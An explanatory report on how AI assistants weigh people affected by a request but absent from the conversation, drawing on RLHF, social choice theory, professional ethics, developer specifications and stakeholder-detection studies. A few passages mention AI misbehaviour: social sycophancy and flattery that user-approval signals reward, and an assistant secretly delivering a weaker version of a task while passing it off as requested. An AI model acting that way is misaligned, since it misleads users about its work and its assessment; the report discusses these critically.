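# Representing people who are affected by an AI assistant's work but absent from the conversation

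## Who the absent parties are and why assistants are built around the user

An AI assistant is a program, running on a large language model, that writes, searches, plans and increasingly acts at a user's request. Much of what users ask for concerns somebody else, such as a letter to a tenant, a check on a prospective babysitter, or a bid to beat another buyer's. That person is absent from the conversation and often never learns of it, yet may gain or lose more from it than the user. How an assistant should take such people into account is a question for ethics, engineering and social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

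The *user* is the person talking to the assistant and making the request. A *principal* is anyone whose instructions the assistant should follow, such as the user or the business that deploys the assistant in its own product. An *absent party* is a person who is affected by a request but cannot take part in the conversation. A person's *stake* is how much better or worse off they would be under one available option than under another. Someone who would fare equally badly under every option therefore has no stake in the choice.

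*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out how Claude models should behave. It distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should weigh, called principals, from the people whose interests it should weigh, and puts third parties in the second group. Some third parties are present in the conversation. When Claude interprets between two speakers, the one who did not ask for an interpreter is not a principal but can still object to a bad translation, while someone absent from a conversation has no chance to object.

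Suppose a manager asks an assistant for a message moving an employee, Dana, to night shifts from Monday, and pastes in a rota with the note "Dana leaves at 5 for her dad". The assistant could write the message as asked (option A), or one that makes the same move with two weeks' notice and asks Dana about any constraints (option B). The manager is the user, Dana is an absent party, and her stake is how differently A and B would affect her.

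The assistant's only information about Dana came from the manager. A description of a person or dispute that comes only from the user is a *one-sided account*, and such accounts are common in everyday requests. *TrustMI* (2026), a study of how far assistants trust their users, has a category for requests that affect a specific other person when the assistant has only the user's version of events. Its examples include preparing for a difficult conversation with someone who reports to the user and wording a complaint to the landlord about a neighbour.

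### Kinds of absent party

Absent parties differ in how a request affects them. *Recipients* read or receive what the assistant helps to write. Dana is one, and so is the supplier in another *TrustMI* request, who gets an escalation email based on the user's account of what the supplier promised.

A *research subject* is someone the user asks the assistant to find or compile information about. For example, a landlord might ask for everything public about an applicant for a flat. The applicant may never see the summary and so never have a chance to correct it.

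A user's competitors can be absent parties. If an assistant helps a roofer win a school repair contract with a better bid, the firm that would otherwise have won loses the work, though nobody in the conversation has mentioned it. Most such losses are fair, but the rival firm's owner is still an absent party, because people can be affected without being wronged.

Dependants rely on one of these people for care, income or a home. For example, a landlord asks an assistant to write a letter ending a tenancy, and the tenant's children have to change schools. The final group consists of many scattered people who are each affected slightly. If a resident asks for help applying to close a street for a Saturday party, the closure might delay several hundred drivers by five minutes each. Together, the drivers may have more at stake than the resident.

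One request can affect several kinds of absent parties. An employer will rely on a reference letter, and the letter also moves one candidate ahead of the other applicants. Some kinds are easier to notice than others. The user usually names the recipient but doesn't mention the tenant's children or the drivers. An assistant can weigh only the people it has noticed, which limits any rule that would give people influence in proportion to their stakes.

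### The single-user assumption

The assistants that handle these requests are designed around one person. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *single-user assumption* for organising information and authority around a primary user. Training also centres on one user, so this report extends the term to cover it.

The pattern starts with the chat format, in which a model receives its input as a list of messages, each labeled by source. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs such as a web browser. The "user" label covers the people at the keyboard and is also a catch-all for other data. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that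 when several people share an assistant, the usual interfaces combine their messages under that label, with names attached.

Dana has no role in the list. If the manager had pasted in an email from her, it would have counted as quoted text, which has no authority under OpenAI's rules unless a principal grants it some. This rule is sensible because web pages and emails can contain planted instructions, and strangers could control an assistant that obeyed whatever it read. But the rule only covers commands, so it doesn't justify ignoring what the quoted text reveals about Dana's situation. Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions inside a shared email as information to take into account.

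Training reinforces the pattern. Developers first fine-tune a model on sample conversations, from which it learns, in Yang and colleagues' description, a single distribution of replies to a single merged context. Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which works in three steps:

1. A rater sees a request $x$ and two replies, and picks one. The record holds the request, the preferred reply $y^+$ and the rejected reply $y^-$.
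2. Developers fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, which gives any reply a single score. They choose it to make the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ as large as possible over all records, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
3. The developers train the assistant to write replies that score highly.

Suppose the manager is the rater and prefers option A because it is ready to send. The record then holds the request and both options, with A marked as preferred. Dana might be glad of night work, or the sudden change might cause her serious hardship. The manager's choice is the same in either case, so the record, the fitted reward and the trained assistant are the same too.

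The same result follows from the standard model of such choices, which Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. In this model, person $n$ picks reply $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(u_n(y) - u_n(y'))$, where $u_n$ is that person's own utility. Given enough comparisons from one rater, the difference between the rewards for the two replies converges to $u_n(y) - u_n(y')$, which does not include Dana's utility. If the rater cares about her, $u_n$ will include some concern for her, but only as much as the rater feels, and only for what the rater imagines her interests to be. With many raters the result is more complicated, but it still depends only on the raters' utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that aligning a system whose decisions affect more than one person is a social choice problem,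 and that standard RLHF largely sidesteps it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, asks whose preferences the models were aligned to. It identifies about 40 contractors, the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and the customers whose prompts supplied the data. To save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, although contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The contractors also could not see where a reply would end up, so they did not know who would read a drafted message. The researchers listed the wider population that a model affects among the stakeholders to consider, but did not claim to have consulted it.

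One remedy would be to choose raters more carefully. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask how a smaller group could represent everyone a system will affect, through representative sampling, election or delegation. They add that some stakeholders, such as small children, may need dedicated representatives. Such a panel could well include shift workers who look after a parent. That would help in typical cases like this, but the manager's conversation would still not include Dana's own circumstances.

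Some developers have replaced paid raters with users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart emoji that users of Meta's assistant attach to roughly one message in a thousand. The hearts cluster in a few areas, including personal writing, which often has a recipient who can't give a heart. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its offline scores for helpfulness and safety declined.

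Training on user approval also discourages assistants from asking questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of tuning chat models in production, reports that people often give a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it. A reward model that learns from thumbs-up therefore favours long answers over questions such as "Does Dana have commitments in the evening?" The developers also found that thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. They decided the signal was too easy to game for direct training and kept it as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. Experiments have since measured a similar behaviour called *social sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to affirm the user's actions and self-image more than the facts warrant.

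Developers can still protect outsiders indirectly. Han and colleagues trained a separate safety reward on expert annotators' judgments and used it alongside the reward based on users' heart reactions. In constitutional AI, a method that Conitzer and colleagues describe, people write a list of principles and a model judges which of two replies fits them better, so a principle about third parties could in theory affect many comparisons. Both methods depend on someone foreseeing the kind of case. The safety reward, for example, was trained on adversarial prompts and completions with harmful intent, which don't resemble a polite message about a shift change.

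Memory and permissions are also built around the user. Chen and colleagues list a single owner of memory, resources and authority, and a single profile of preferences, among the signs of a single-user assistant. The owner can connect a mailbox or calendar that holds years of other people's messages. Some studies in their review found that personal agents could piece together sensitive facts about a user's friends and relatives from such records. An account may therefore hold a lot of information about an absent party, who has no access to it and so cannot state a preference, correct an error or withdraw consent there.

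Giving an assistant several users would not by itself solve this, since an absent party is not a user. An experiment by Yang and colleagues is more encouraging. They had assistants schedule meetings under identical constraints, either with every participant speaking or with a single organiser who answered from the participants' calendars. For each of four models from 2024 or 2025, the success rate was 15 to 32 percentage points higher with the organiser alone, judged against the original participants' constraints. People who said nothing therefore did better, provided that someone else supplied their constraints in full, whereas Dana's manager supplied only a rota with one note on it.

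### What research has covered

The review by Chen and colleagues, which covers work up to September 2026, is the most useful overview of research on people beyond the user. It is a scoping review, so it charts what the literature covers and does not estimate effect sizes. They screened 3,470 titles and abstracts, read 237 papers in full and kept 48, then found ten more through Google Scholar and citations. Of these 58 studies, 53 date from 2025 or 2026. The review counts *risk instances*, the smallest traceable cases in which an assistant organised around one user came to involve another person and a risk followed. It identifies 118, of which 94 are supported by empirical evidence from the study that reports them and 24 rest on argument.

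Some instances involve more than one type of person, so the review makes 123 assignments of people to roles:

| Role of the additional person | Assignments | Class in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Co-users and collaborators | 56 | direct |
| Recipients and interlocutors of the user | 41 | direct |
| Members of groups sharing an assistant or its infrastructure | 3 | direct |
| People nearby whom sensors capture, or whom the output reaches | 15 | indirect |
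| People represented in the assistant's information | 8 | indirect |

Indirectly involved people account for 23 assignments, or 18.7%, and only eight of those concern people represented through information, the group closest to research subjects. But the review classes recipients as directly involved even when they are absent from the conversation, so it would count Dana as direct although she cannot talk to the assistant. Counting all recipients as absent would raise the share to 52%, which is too high because some of them talk to the assistant themselves.

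The rules for including studies also exclude many people whom an assistant affects only through its advice. A study qualified only if an additional person entered the assistant's operation, for instance by using it or by having their information or behaviour drawn into it, and only if it traced an identifiable risk to that involvement. The rival roofer falls outside these rules because no file mentions the firm and its owner never reads the bid. Chen and colleagues warn that their counts estimate neither how often harms occur nor how severe they are, and a single study contributed eight of the 118 instances. The count of eight assignments for people represented through information reflects where researchers have looked, so it isn't evidence that assistants seldom neglect these people.

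## What an assistant owes people outside the conversation

An assistant's developer has to decide how much Dana's interests should count when they conflict with the manager's. Most answers come close to one of three roles. An *advocate* does the best it can for the user, limited only by fixed prohibitions, such as those against fraud and threats. A *considerate agent* also works for the user, but gives other people's wellbeing some weight even where no prohibition applies. An *impartial weigher* gives everyone's interests the same weight, including the user's.

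A simple formula shows the difference. Let $U$ stand for how good an option is for the user and $W$ for how good it is for everyone else, on a single scale. After setting aside anything prohibited, the assistant favours the option with the highest value of

$$U + \lambda W$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight it gives to outsiders. An advocate has a $\lambda$ of 0, an impartial weigher has a $\lambda$ of 1, and a considerate agent is somewhere in between.

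Suppose option A, the immediate move, is better for the manager by 2 units, while option B, which gives two weeks' notice and asks about constraints, is better for Dana by 6. The assistant favours B if $6\lambda > 2$, or $\lambda > 1/3$. An advocate favours A, an impartial weigher favours B, and a considerate agent could favour either. Real assistants don't calculate such sums, and the units are invented. Still, the example shows that the instruction to "consider other people" is incomplete until someone decides how much weight their interests get.

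### The case for each role

There are practical reasons for the advocate's loyalty. The manager knows the business, knows Dana and will answer for the decision, while the assistant has seen only one rota and one note. An assistant that held back for Dana's sake would often be acting on a guess. People also confide more in a helper that is on their side. Partisanship can even lead to fair outcomes, as in a trial, where each side's lawyer looks for weak points in the other's case.

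But unlike a trial, the manager's conversation has no judge, and Dana doesn't get to speak in it. Defenders of the advocate can reply that the conversation is only one step, since Dana can answer the message, employment law still applies, and the manager may think again. This reply is stronger for some people than for others. A rival roofer can submit its own bid, and the school will compare the two. Dana has less protection, because her shifts change on Monday. An applicant for a flat who never learns of the landlord's summary has almost no protection.

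A considerate agent can do other people a lot of good with little inconvenience to the user. Asking Dana about her constraints takes one sentence and may save the manager from an empty shift. Good employees do this unprompted, and most users would probably approve. But "some weight" is vague, so users can't tell in advance how far the assistant will go for them. The company that trains it also makes a single choice about $\lambda$ that affects millions of people's dealings with each other.

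Openness solves part of this problem. If the assistant suggests B, explains why and lets the manager choose A anyway, its concern for Dana mostly affects details that the manager left open. The company still has to decide which harms are so bad that the user's choice is no longer final.

The argument for impartial weighing is that Dana's evenings matter just as much even though the manager opened the app first. If she later asks the same model to help her reply, a model that acts as an advocate will argue as hard for her as it did for the manager, although the facts about the shift are the same. But an assistant that applied impartiality to every reply would be hard to use. If the rival roofer's firm is close to bankruptcy, it has a reason to write its user a weak bid. Users couldn't safely confide in such an assistant, and it would overrule them based on one-sided accounts.

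Someone who favours impartiality can answer that people should be impartial when choosing the rules for assistants, but that the rules need not require impartiality in every reply. Competitive bidding tends to get schools better roofs for less money, but only if every bidder tries to win. Someone who cared equally about everyone would therefore want assistants to write strong bids for the bidders they help. Similar reasoning supports loyalty in legal defence and confidential advice.

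This answer works, but it implies that assistants should be partial to their users. It also suggests that they should be more partial where rivals, judges or laws protect the other side than where nothing else does. The result is a considerate agent with a principled way of setting $\lambda$, which gives Dana and the flat applicant more weight than the rival roofer.

### Lawyers, fiduciaries and society

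Lawyers are the closest human model for the advocate, and even they have duties to people who are not their clients. US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. It also requires them to disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids it.

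Rule 4.4 forbids lawyers to use tactics whose only substantial purpose is to embarrass, delay or burden a third person, or to gather evidence in ways that violate that person's legal rights. Under the official comment on the rule, lawyers must put their clients' interests ahead of other people's but may not disregard those people's rights.

Option A would pass both rules because it contains no false statement and the manager has a genuine reason to fill the night shift. If the manager wanted the message to blame head office for a decision it never made, an assistant following Rule 4.1 would refuse. If the manager wanted to add paperwork just to wear Dana down, Rule 4.4 would apply. The two rules therefore prohibit lies and spite but not ordinary thoughtlessness. Rule 2.1 partly fills this gap by allowing lawyers to raise moral and social considerations when they advise a client. A lawyer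 could ask how Dana will cope while still working for the manager.

A *fiduciary*, such as a doctor, lawyer or investment adviser, has a legal duty to act in another person's best interests. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) proposes a similar standard for conversational assistants, or in practice for the companies that build and deploy them. The proposal responds to an imbalance of power, since users confide in systems that present themselves as advisers but could secretly favour an advertiser. If payday lenders funded its developer, for example, a fiduciary assistant that recommended small-business loans would have to disclose this.

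Loyalty in this sense mainly rules out self-dealing, so it doesn't require an assistant to be ruthless towards others, but it gives them little protection. Erickson would let a fiduciary assistant refuse illegal or highly unethical acts. Which other harms it should prevent might depend, Erickson suggests, on factors such as how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it falls on the user alone or on others.

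Erickson's privacy rule also centres on the user. The assistant would normally need the user's explicit permission to share what it has learned, apparently even when the information is about someone else. The manager could therefore let it share the note about Dana's father. Dana might still benefit indirectly, because Erickson wants assistants to gently challenge users' impulses and not flatter them.

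The fiduciary model has two main parties, the user and the provider. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, published by Google DeepMind in 2024, Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and colleagues describe alignment as a relation among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. In their view, an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. It can favour the developer over the user, or the user over society, for instance by helping the user dominate other people. It can also favour society over the user by restricting the user's freedom too much for a collective goal.

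This account treats excessive concern for outsiders as a failure too, which the lawyers' rules and the fiduciary proposal do less clearly. Its weakness here is that "society" has to cover both the general public and one employee, and a message can be harmless to the public but very bad for Dana. The word "disproportionately" also leaves open what the right proportions are. One possible answer is to weight people by what each has at stake.

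### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution generally puts being ethical ahead of being helpful to users and to operators, the businesses that deploy Claude. A serious harm to someone else should therefore usually outweigh a user's wishes. However, Claude is supposed to weigh these priorities together, not use the lower ones only to break ties. Anthropic expects the priorities to conflict rarely, since most requests are everyday tasks.

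In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party "but without representing their interests". If it negotiates rent for a tenant, it shouldn't invent a cheaper offer from another landlord, but it needn't reveal that the tenant would pay more. Rule 4.1 holds lawyers to a similar standard of honesty but doesn't require them to be considerate.

Anthropic also considers cases where what users want conflicts with the wellbeing of third parties. It asks Claude to act in the most beneficial way, like a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. The instruction sounds like impartial weighing, but the comparison describes an advocate, since a contractor who follows the codes doesn't usually ask whether a lawful extension will darken the neighbour's kitchen. The constitution then lists factors for judging potentially harmful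 requests, including how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether there was consent, how vulnerable those involved are and how directly Claude would contribute.

Some of these passages are easy to reconcile because they address different questions. The negotiation passage covers whose case Claude should argue, and the harm factors cover whether and how it should help. For example, Claude can decline to argue for the landlord and still refuse to help the tenant threaten him.

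The contractor comparison is harder to reconcile with the harm factors, because safety codes are fixed in advance and apply to every building, while the factors require judgment in each case. If moving Dana to nights is legal, an assistant following the contractor's example would go ahead, but one using the harm factors would also consider that her father may depend on her in the evenings.

The constitution is less explicit about people who are absent from the conversation. Anthropic gives "third parties in the conversation" as its example of people whose interests count, and asks Claude to keep caring about the humans in a conversation who are not its principals. The non-principals it lists are humans who take part, other AI agents, and inputs such as documents and search results. Dana appears only in an input, the rota. The rule against lying covers anyone Claude is interacting with, but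 the manager will send Dana the message.

Absent people have some protection. Claude should consider the wellbeing of "any non-principals where relevant", and it shouldn't side with an operator against a user if that would cause significant harm to third parties. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to help anyone make defamatory claims about real people, who are usually absent. The constitution is fairly clear about serious harm to absent people but much less clear about everyday consideration for them, and nothing in its reasoning justifies that difference. If the other side in a negotiation deserves consideration, someone who can't object to a bad outcome deserves at least as much.

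The protections for users suggest one way to fill this gap. Whatever an operator instructs, Claude should by default treat users with basic dignity, never deceive them in ways that could cause real harm, and never help with clearly illegal actions against them. Anthropic's reason is that users need assurance that no operator can turn Claude against their basic interests. These protections cover only users, but a user can turn an assistant against an absent person in much the same way. A similar minimum for absent people would add little to what a considerate agent already does, but it would make it easier to predict how an assistant will treat them.

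Other passages limit how far Claude should go on an outsider's behalf. Anthropic doesn't want it to refuse reasonable requests over unlikely harms, lecture people, assume bad intent or secretly deliver a weaker version of what they asked for, as an assistant would if it wrote option B and passed it off as option A.

Users also have a right to decide matters within their "own life and purview". The rota is within the manager's purview, but it also affects Dana's evenings, which are part of her own life. The principle doesn't settle such overlaps.

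### OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* protects outsiders mainly by limiting what users can ask for. It describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", and one of its goals is to prevent serious harm to users or others (OpenAI, 2025). Users and developers cannot override the highest-ranking rules, known as root rules. Most of these are prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm to people or breaking the law. Otherwise, the assistant should obey. This is close to the advocate's role, and option A would break none of the rules just listed.

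The same version's discussion of mistakes also covers harm to outsiders. One of its examples of an error in carrying out a task is sharing inaccurate, damaging information about a person, which social media may then amplify. This could easily happen to a research subject. The high-level commitment on privacy is narrower, since it covers individuals "in their interactions with AI", and a research subject may never have interacted with the assistant.

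OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to "the circumstances of those affected". Dana is among those affected, and option B asks about her circumstances.

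This moves OpenAI's approach towards the considerate agent, although other changes move it away. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old and finds that OpenAI moved the section on controlling side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. According to an AI model he consulted, this made no practical difference, given what users could already do. OpenAI also removed the separate section called "love humanity", though some of the idea remains. However, the description of root rules now puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information, which should help research subjects.

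One passage that Mowshowitz quotes shows how an absent person's interests can depend on the user's. The model may point out that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. This reason concerns the user, so it helps the recipient only if the user is likely to have regrets. If the manager would never regret moving Dana at short notice, the reason does not apply, and only care and harm minimisation can protect her.

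The new version therefore treats outsiders' interests as limits on instructions, protects outsiders through rules on privacy and harm, and treats their circumstances as deserving attention. It is still unclear how much attention. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, but that doesn't settle how much weight intent should have against outsiders' interests. Examples could have helped, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. One such case is a lawful, clearly worded request that may be hard on someone else.

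### Speaking for someone who never authorised it

Giving Dana's interests some weight is different from speaking for her. A lawyer can speak for a client because the client hired them. Dana has asked nobody to speak for her and doesn't know about the conversation, so the assistant would need some other authority to tell the manager "Dana can't accept this".

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin describes representation as making present something that is not literally present. She distinguishes several forms. Representatives may have authority granted by the people they represent, or they may have to answer to those people afterwards. They may also resemble the people they represent, symbolize them, or act for them. For Pitkin, acting for people means acting in their interests in a way that is responsive to them.

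An assistant that spoke for Dana would do badly by most of these standards. She hasn't authorised it, she can't question or dismiss it, and it doesn't resemble her. It could try to act in her interests, but it can't respond to her wishes without hearing from her, and a few words on a rota don't count as hearing from her.

A representative doesn't always need authorisation from the person represented. Guardians, for example, legitimately speak for small children who never chose them. But the law gives a guardian that role, and courts can review what the guardian does and appoint someone else. No comparable body appoints an assistant to speak for Dana or checks what it says. Dana is also an adult who can speak for herself once someone asks her.

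The political theorist Michael Saward takes a more flexible view. In *The Representative Claim*, published in 2010, he argues that representation consists of claims that people make, and that unelected figures such as campaigners and celebrities can make them too. A claim has five elements, which the sentence "Dana can't work nights because she looks after her father" illustrates:

- The *maker* is whoever puts the claim forward, here the assistant.
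- The *subject* is whoever is supposed to stand for others, here the assistant again.
- The *object* is a picture of those others, in this case Dana as a carer.
- The *referent* is the real Dana.
- The *audience* is the manager.

The distinction between the object (Dana as the claim portrays her) and the referent (Dana herself) matters most here. The note reads only "Dana leaves at 5 for her dad". She might cook his dinner, or he might give her a lift home. She might also prefer night work. On Saward's view, the legitimacy of a claim depends largely on whether the people it is about accept it. Dana never hears this claim, so she can't accept or reject it. Only the manager can judge it, and the manager's interests conflict with hers.

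The assistant claims less when it takes Dana into account than when it speaks for her. It could tell the manager that the note suggests Dana may have an evening commitment, and include a question about it in the message. The manager would then know that this is an inference from the rota, and Dana could correct it. If the assistant spoke for Dana, the manager might also feel that someone had already consulted her and so not bother to ask.

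The distinction is in how much authority the assistant gives its picture of Dana's interests. One could object that this is thin, because the assistant can't weigh those interests without forming a picture of them, and the picture may be wrong in either case. But OpenAI draws a similar line for users in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, where it says the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The same should hold for Dana, who has had even less chance to decide anything.

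The objection is stronger for people nobody will ever ask, such as drivers delayed by a street party. If the assistant doesn't mention them, perhaps no one will. But it can say that a Saturday closure will delay several hundred people without claiming that they oppose the party, which some of them may be driving to attend. The resident needs to know about the delay whether or not the drivers object.

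## Working out who a request will affect

An assistant has to think of the drivers affected by a street closure before it can mention them. Users who ask for a letter or a bid describe the document but seldom list the people it will affect. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), current AI agents also lack an explicit model of the people their actions might affect. An assistant can build a rough model for each request by checking four sources of clues, starting with the easiest.

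### Where to look

Users name some of the affected people in their requests. The manager writes "Dana", so the assistant can be almost certain that Dana exists and that the message concerns her. Mistakes are still possible, since some names belong to companies, fictional characters or people who have died. Users also refer to people without naming them, as in "the new tenant" or "my ex".

The kind of task can imply that other people will be affected. A letter has a reader, a bid usually has rivals, and a shift change leaves a gap that somebody has to fill. To find these people, the assistant can ask who will read the finished work, who will rely on it, and who would get what the user wants if the user didn't. The assistant can be fairly sure from the task that such people exist without knowing who they are. It can still be wrong in unusual cases, such as when a school has invited only one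 roofer to bid.

Attached material, such as a forwarded email or a rota, may hint at other people the request will affect. Its author was usually writing for someone who knew the background, so the hints are ambiguous. The assistant should take them seriously but consider more than one reading.

Hints are also easy to lose among irrelevant details. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short scenarios, then repeat the task with an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat added. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed similar. The average similarity between a model's lists with and without these additions was 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated scenarios.

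This is encouraging, but Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score by giving the same generic answer every time. An average can also hide the omission of one person. If seven of eight features matched at 0.88 and the eighth at 0.60, the average would still be about 0.85. Kilov and colleagues' scenarios also state the moral problem clearly among irrelevant details, whereas the clue in the manager's rota is itself a detail that seems irrelevant.

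General knowledge is the last source, and the hardest to use well. A landlord's request may give no sign of whether the tenant has children, which leaves the assistant with only how common that is. If a third of similar tenants live with children, it should put the chance that this one does at about a third, and lower it if the request mentions a studio flat. The assistant can be much more confident that a request will affect someone in a large group. Some drivers will almost certainly use the street on a Saturday, even if nobody can say which ones. General knowledge can also lead to stereotyping, for example if the assistant assumes that Dana has children because she is a woman.

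### Listing people before answering

One way to search more thoroughly is to have the model list the people involved before it answers. Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues (2024), in *Skin-in-the-Game*, built a method for moral reasoning around this idea. It uses six prompts:

1. Identify the stakeholders, including the main character, and imagine being the main character.
2. Explain the main character's motives and whether they fit accepted social norms.
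3. Imagine all the possible consequences for each stakeholder.
4. Take the place of each stakeholder and judge how much the action affects them.
5. Describe the best and worst outcomes and how likely each is.
6. Summarise the outcomes and their likelihood.

The model then judges the main character's action.

Sel and colleagues tested the first prompt on 1,000 examples from Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday situations with labels for the characters involved. They counted an answer as correct only if it included every labelled character. GPT-4 was correct 98% of the time, and six weaker models were correct 90% to 93% of the time.

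The test seems to have been easy. Ada, a small early model, passed 91% of the time, although it did no better than chance on the harder of the method's moral tests. The test did not penalize extra names, so a model could pass by listing far more people than the request would affect. GPT-4 marked the answers, including its own.

The method also raised GPT-4's score on MMLU Moral Scenarios from 78% with a plain prompt to 86%. Each question describes two unrelated actions and asks which, if any, are clearly wrong, so the score measures moral judgement rather than the ability to detect who is affected. A model can recognise that lying to leave work early is wrong without thinking of the colleagues who have to cover.

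Listing people may not have caused the improvement. When Sel and colleagues added the prompts one at a time, GPT-4 scored 66% at the stage that added the question about motives, worse than with no extra prompts. Its score recovered as they added the later steps. Across the models, the largest gains came from taking each stakeholder's place and from assessing risks. Listing people apparently does little to improve moral judgement until the model considers what will happen to them.

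More recent models can do this in a single answer. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, tested GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a fast version of Grok 4.1 on 100 everyday dilemmas. When told to think step by step, the models gave answers that named at most one stakeholder 15% to 31% of the time. That share fell to about 1% or less when the models were told to describe a protagonist, list the stakeholders, follow the consequences at least two steps ahead, state what was uncertain, and only then decide. In a smaller sample, the average number of stakeholders named rose from 3.1 to 5.1.

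They also removed parts of the prompt to see what each one did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named fewer stakeholders without the instruction to list them. Removing the instruction about consequences also reduced the number, but by less, probably because tracing a consequence leads to the person it affects. An assistant should therefore ask what happens next as well as who is involved. Even a general request to explore every relevant perspective in detail reduced the share of answers that named at most one party to 3% or less.

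This study's weakness is that it had no answer key, so the counts can't show whether the extra people were real or whether someone important was still missing. In one dilemma, a project manager's colleague falls seriously ill. The ordinary answer mentioned only the colleague, while the longer one named her Maya and added the project manager, the team, a leadership sponsor, customers and compliance. The team and the sponsor each raise the count by one, although the team is a safe inference and the sponsor may not exist.

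Another line of work does use answer keys, but the keys list moral considerations rather than people. In *MoReBench* (2025), experts wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning about each of 1,000 scenarios. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) had models write their own criteria for 100 of these scenarios, and the best models captured 89% of the experts' considerations. It also found that 44% of the experts' rubrics broke MoReBench's own rule that criteria should be general. A consideration such as "promises matter" doesn't identify anyone, so a model could do well on this test and still overlook the tenant's child.

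All these studies ask models to examine a moral situation, but the manager only asks for a message, and nothing in the request signals a dilemma. In ordinary drafting work, assistants probably notice fewer of the people affected than these results suggest.

### Missed people and invented people

A list can leave out someone real or include someone who doesn't exist. *Recall* is the share of affected people who appear on the list. *Precision* is the share of people on the list who are really affected.

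Suppose a landlord asks for a letter ending a tenancy, which would affect four absent parties. The tenant would lose 10 units of wellbeing, the tenant's daughter 8 by changing schools, the letting agent 1 in fees, and a neighbour friendly with the family 1. One assistant lists the tenant, the agent, the neighbour and a lodger who doesn't exist. Another lists only the tenant and the daughter.

| List | Recall | Precision | Stake-weighted recall |
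|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant, agent, neighbour, imaginary lodger | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| Tenant, daughter | 50% | 100% | 90% |

The first list has higher recall even though it leaves out a child who would have to change schools. *Stake-weighted recall* corrects this by measuring how much of the total stake the list covers:

$$R_s = \frac{\text{total stake of the real people on the list}}{\text{total stake of everyone really affected}}$$

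The first list covers 12 of the 20 units and the second covers 18. The difference matters because the assistant will give no weight to anyone missing from the list when it compares its options.

Stake-weighted recall also depends less on how an evaluator groups people. An evaluator could list several hundred drivers as one entry or several hundred, and the choice would change ordinary recall a lot, but the drivers' total stake is the same either way. The drawback is that somebody other than the assistant under test has to estimate the stakes. The assistant would assign no stake to anyone it hadn't noticed, so it would always appear to have covered everything.

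An evaluator can also calculate recall for one kind of absent party at a time. An assistant's *detection rate* for a given kind is the share of affected people of that kind whom it notices. An assistant might have a detection rate close to 100% for recipients but a very low one for dependants.

Ofsa and Topcu (2025), in *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, checked lists of stakeholders from GPT-3.5, which is now very old, against an answer key. They asked the model 25 times who had a stake in a crewed NASA mission to the dwarf planet Ceres. Their key had 12 entries, a few of which were not people or organisations. On average, the model found 6.76 of the 12, a recall of 56%. It also gave an average of 4.80 entries that were too specific, such as a particular laboratory, and 0.20 that were wrong. Its precision was about 57% if the overly specific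 entries count as errors and 98% if they don't.

The model listed NASA's administration every time but the crew only about half the time, even though the prompt mentioned a crew of four. It often confused the astronauts with the committee that selects them. Under ordinary recall, missing the crew counts no more than missing a regulator, although the crew's lives were at stake.

Repeating the question can help when the model misses someone only some of the time. If it finds the crew half the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will find them seven times in eight. But repetition won't help with someone the model consistently misses. Ofsa and Topcu report that the model consistently missed the US government, which was paying for the mission.

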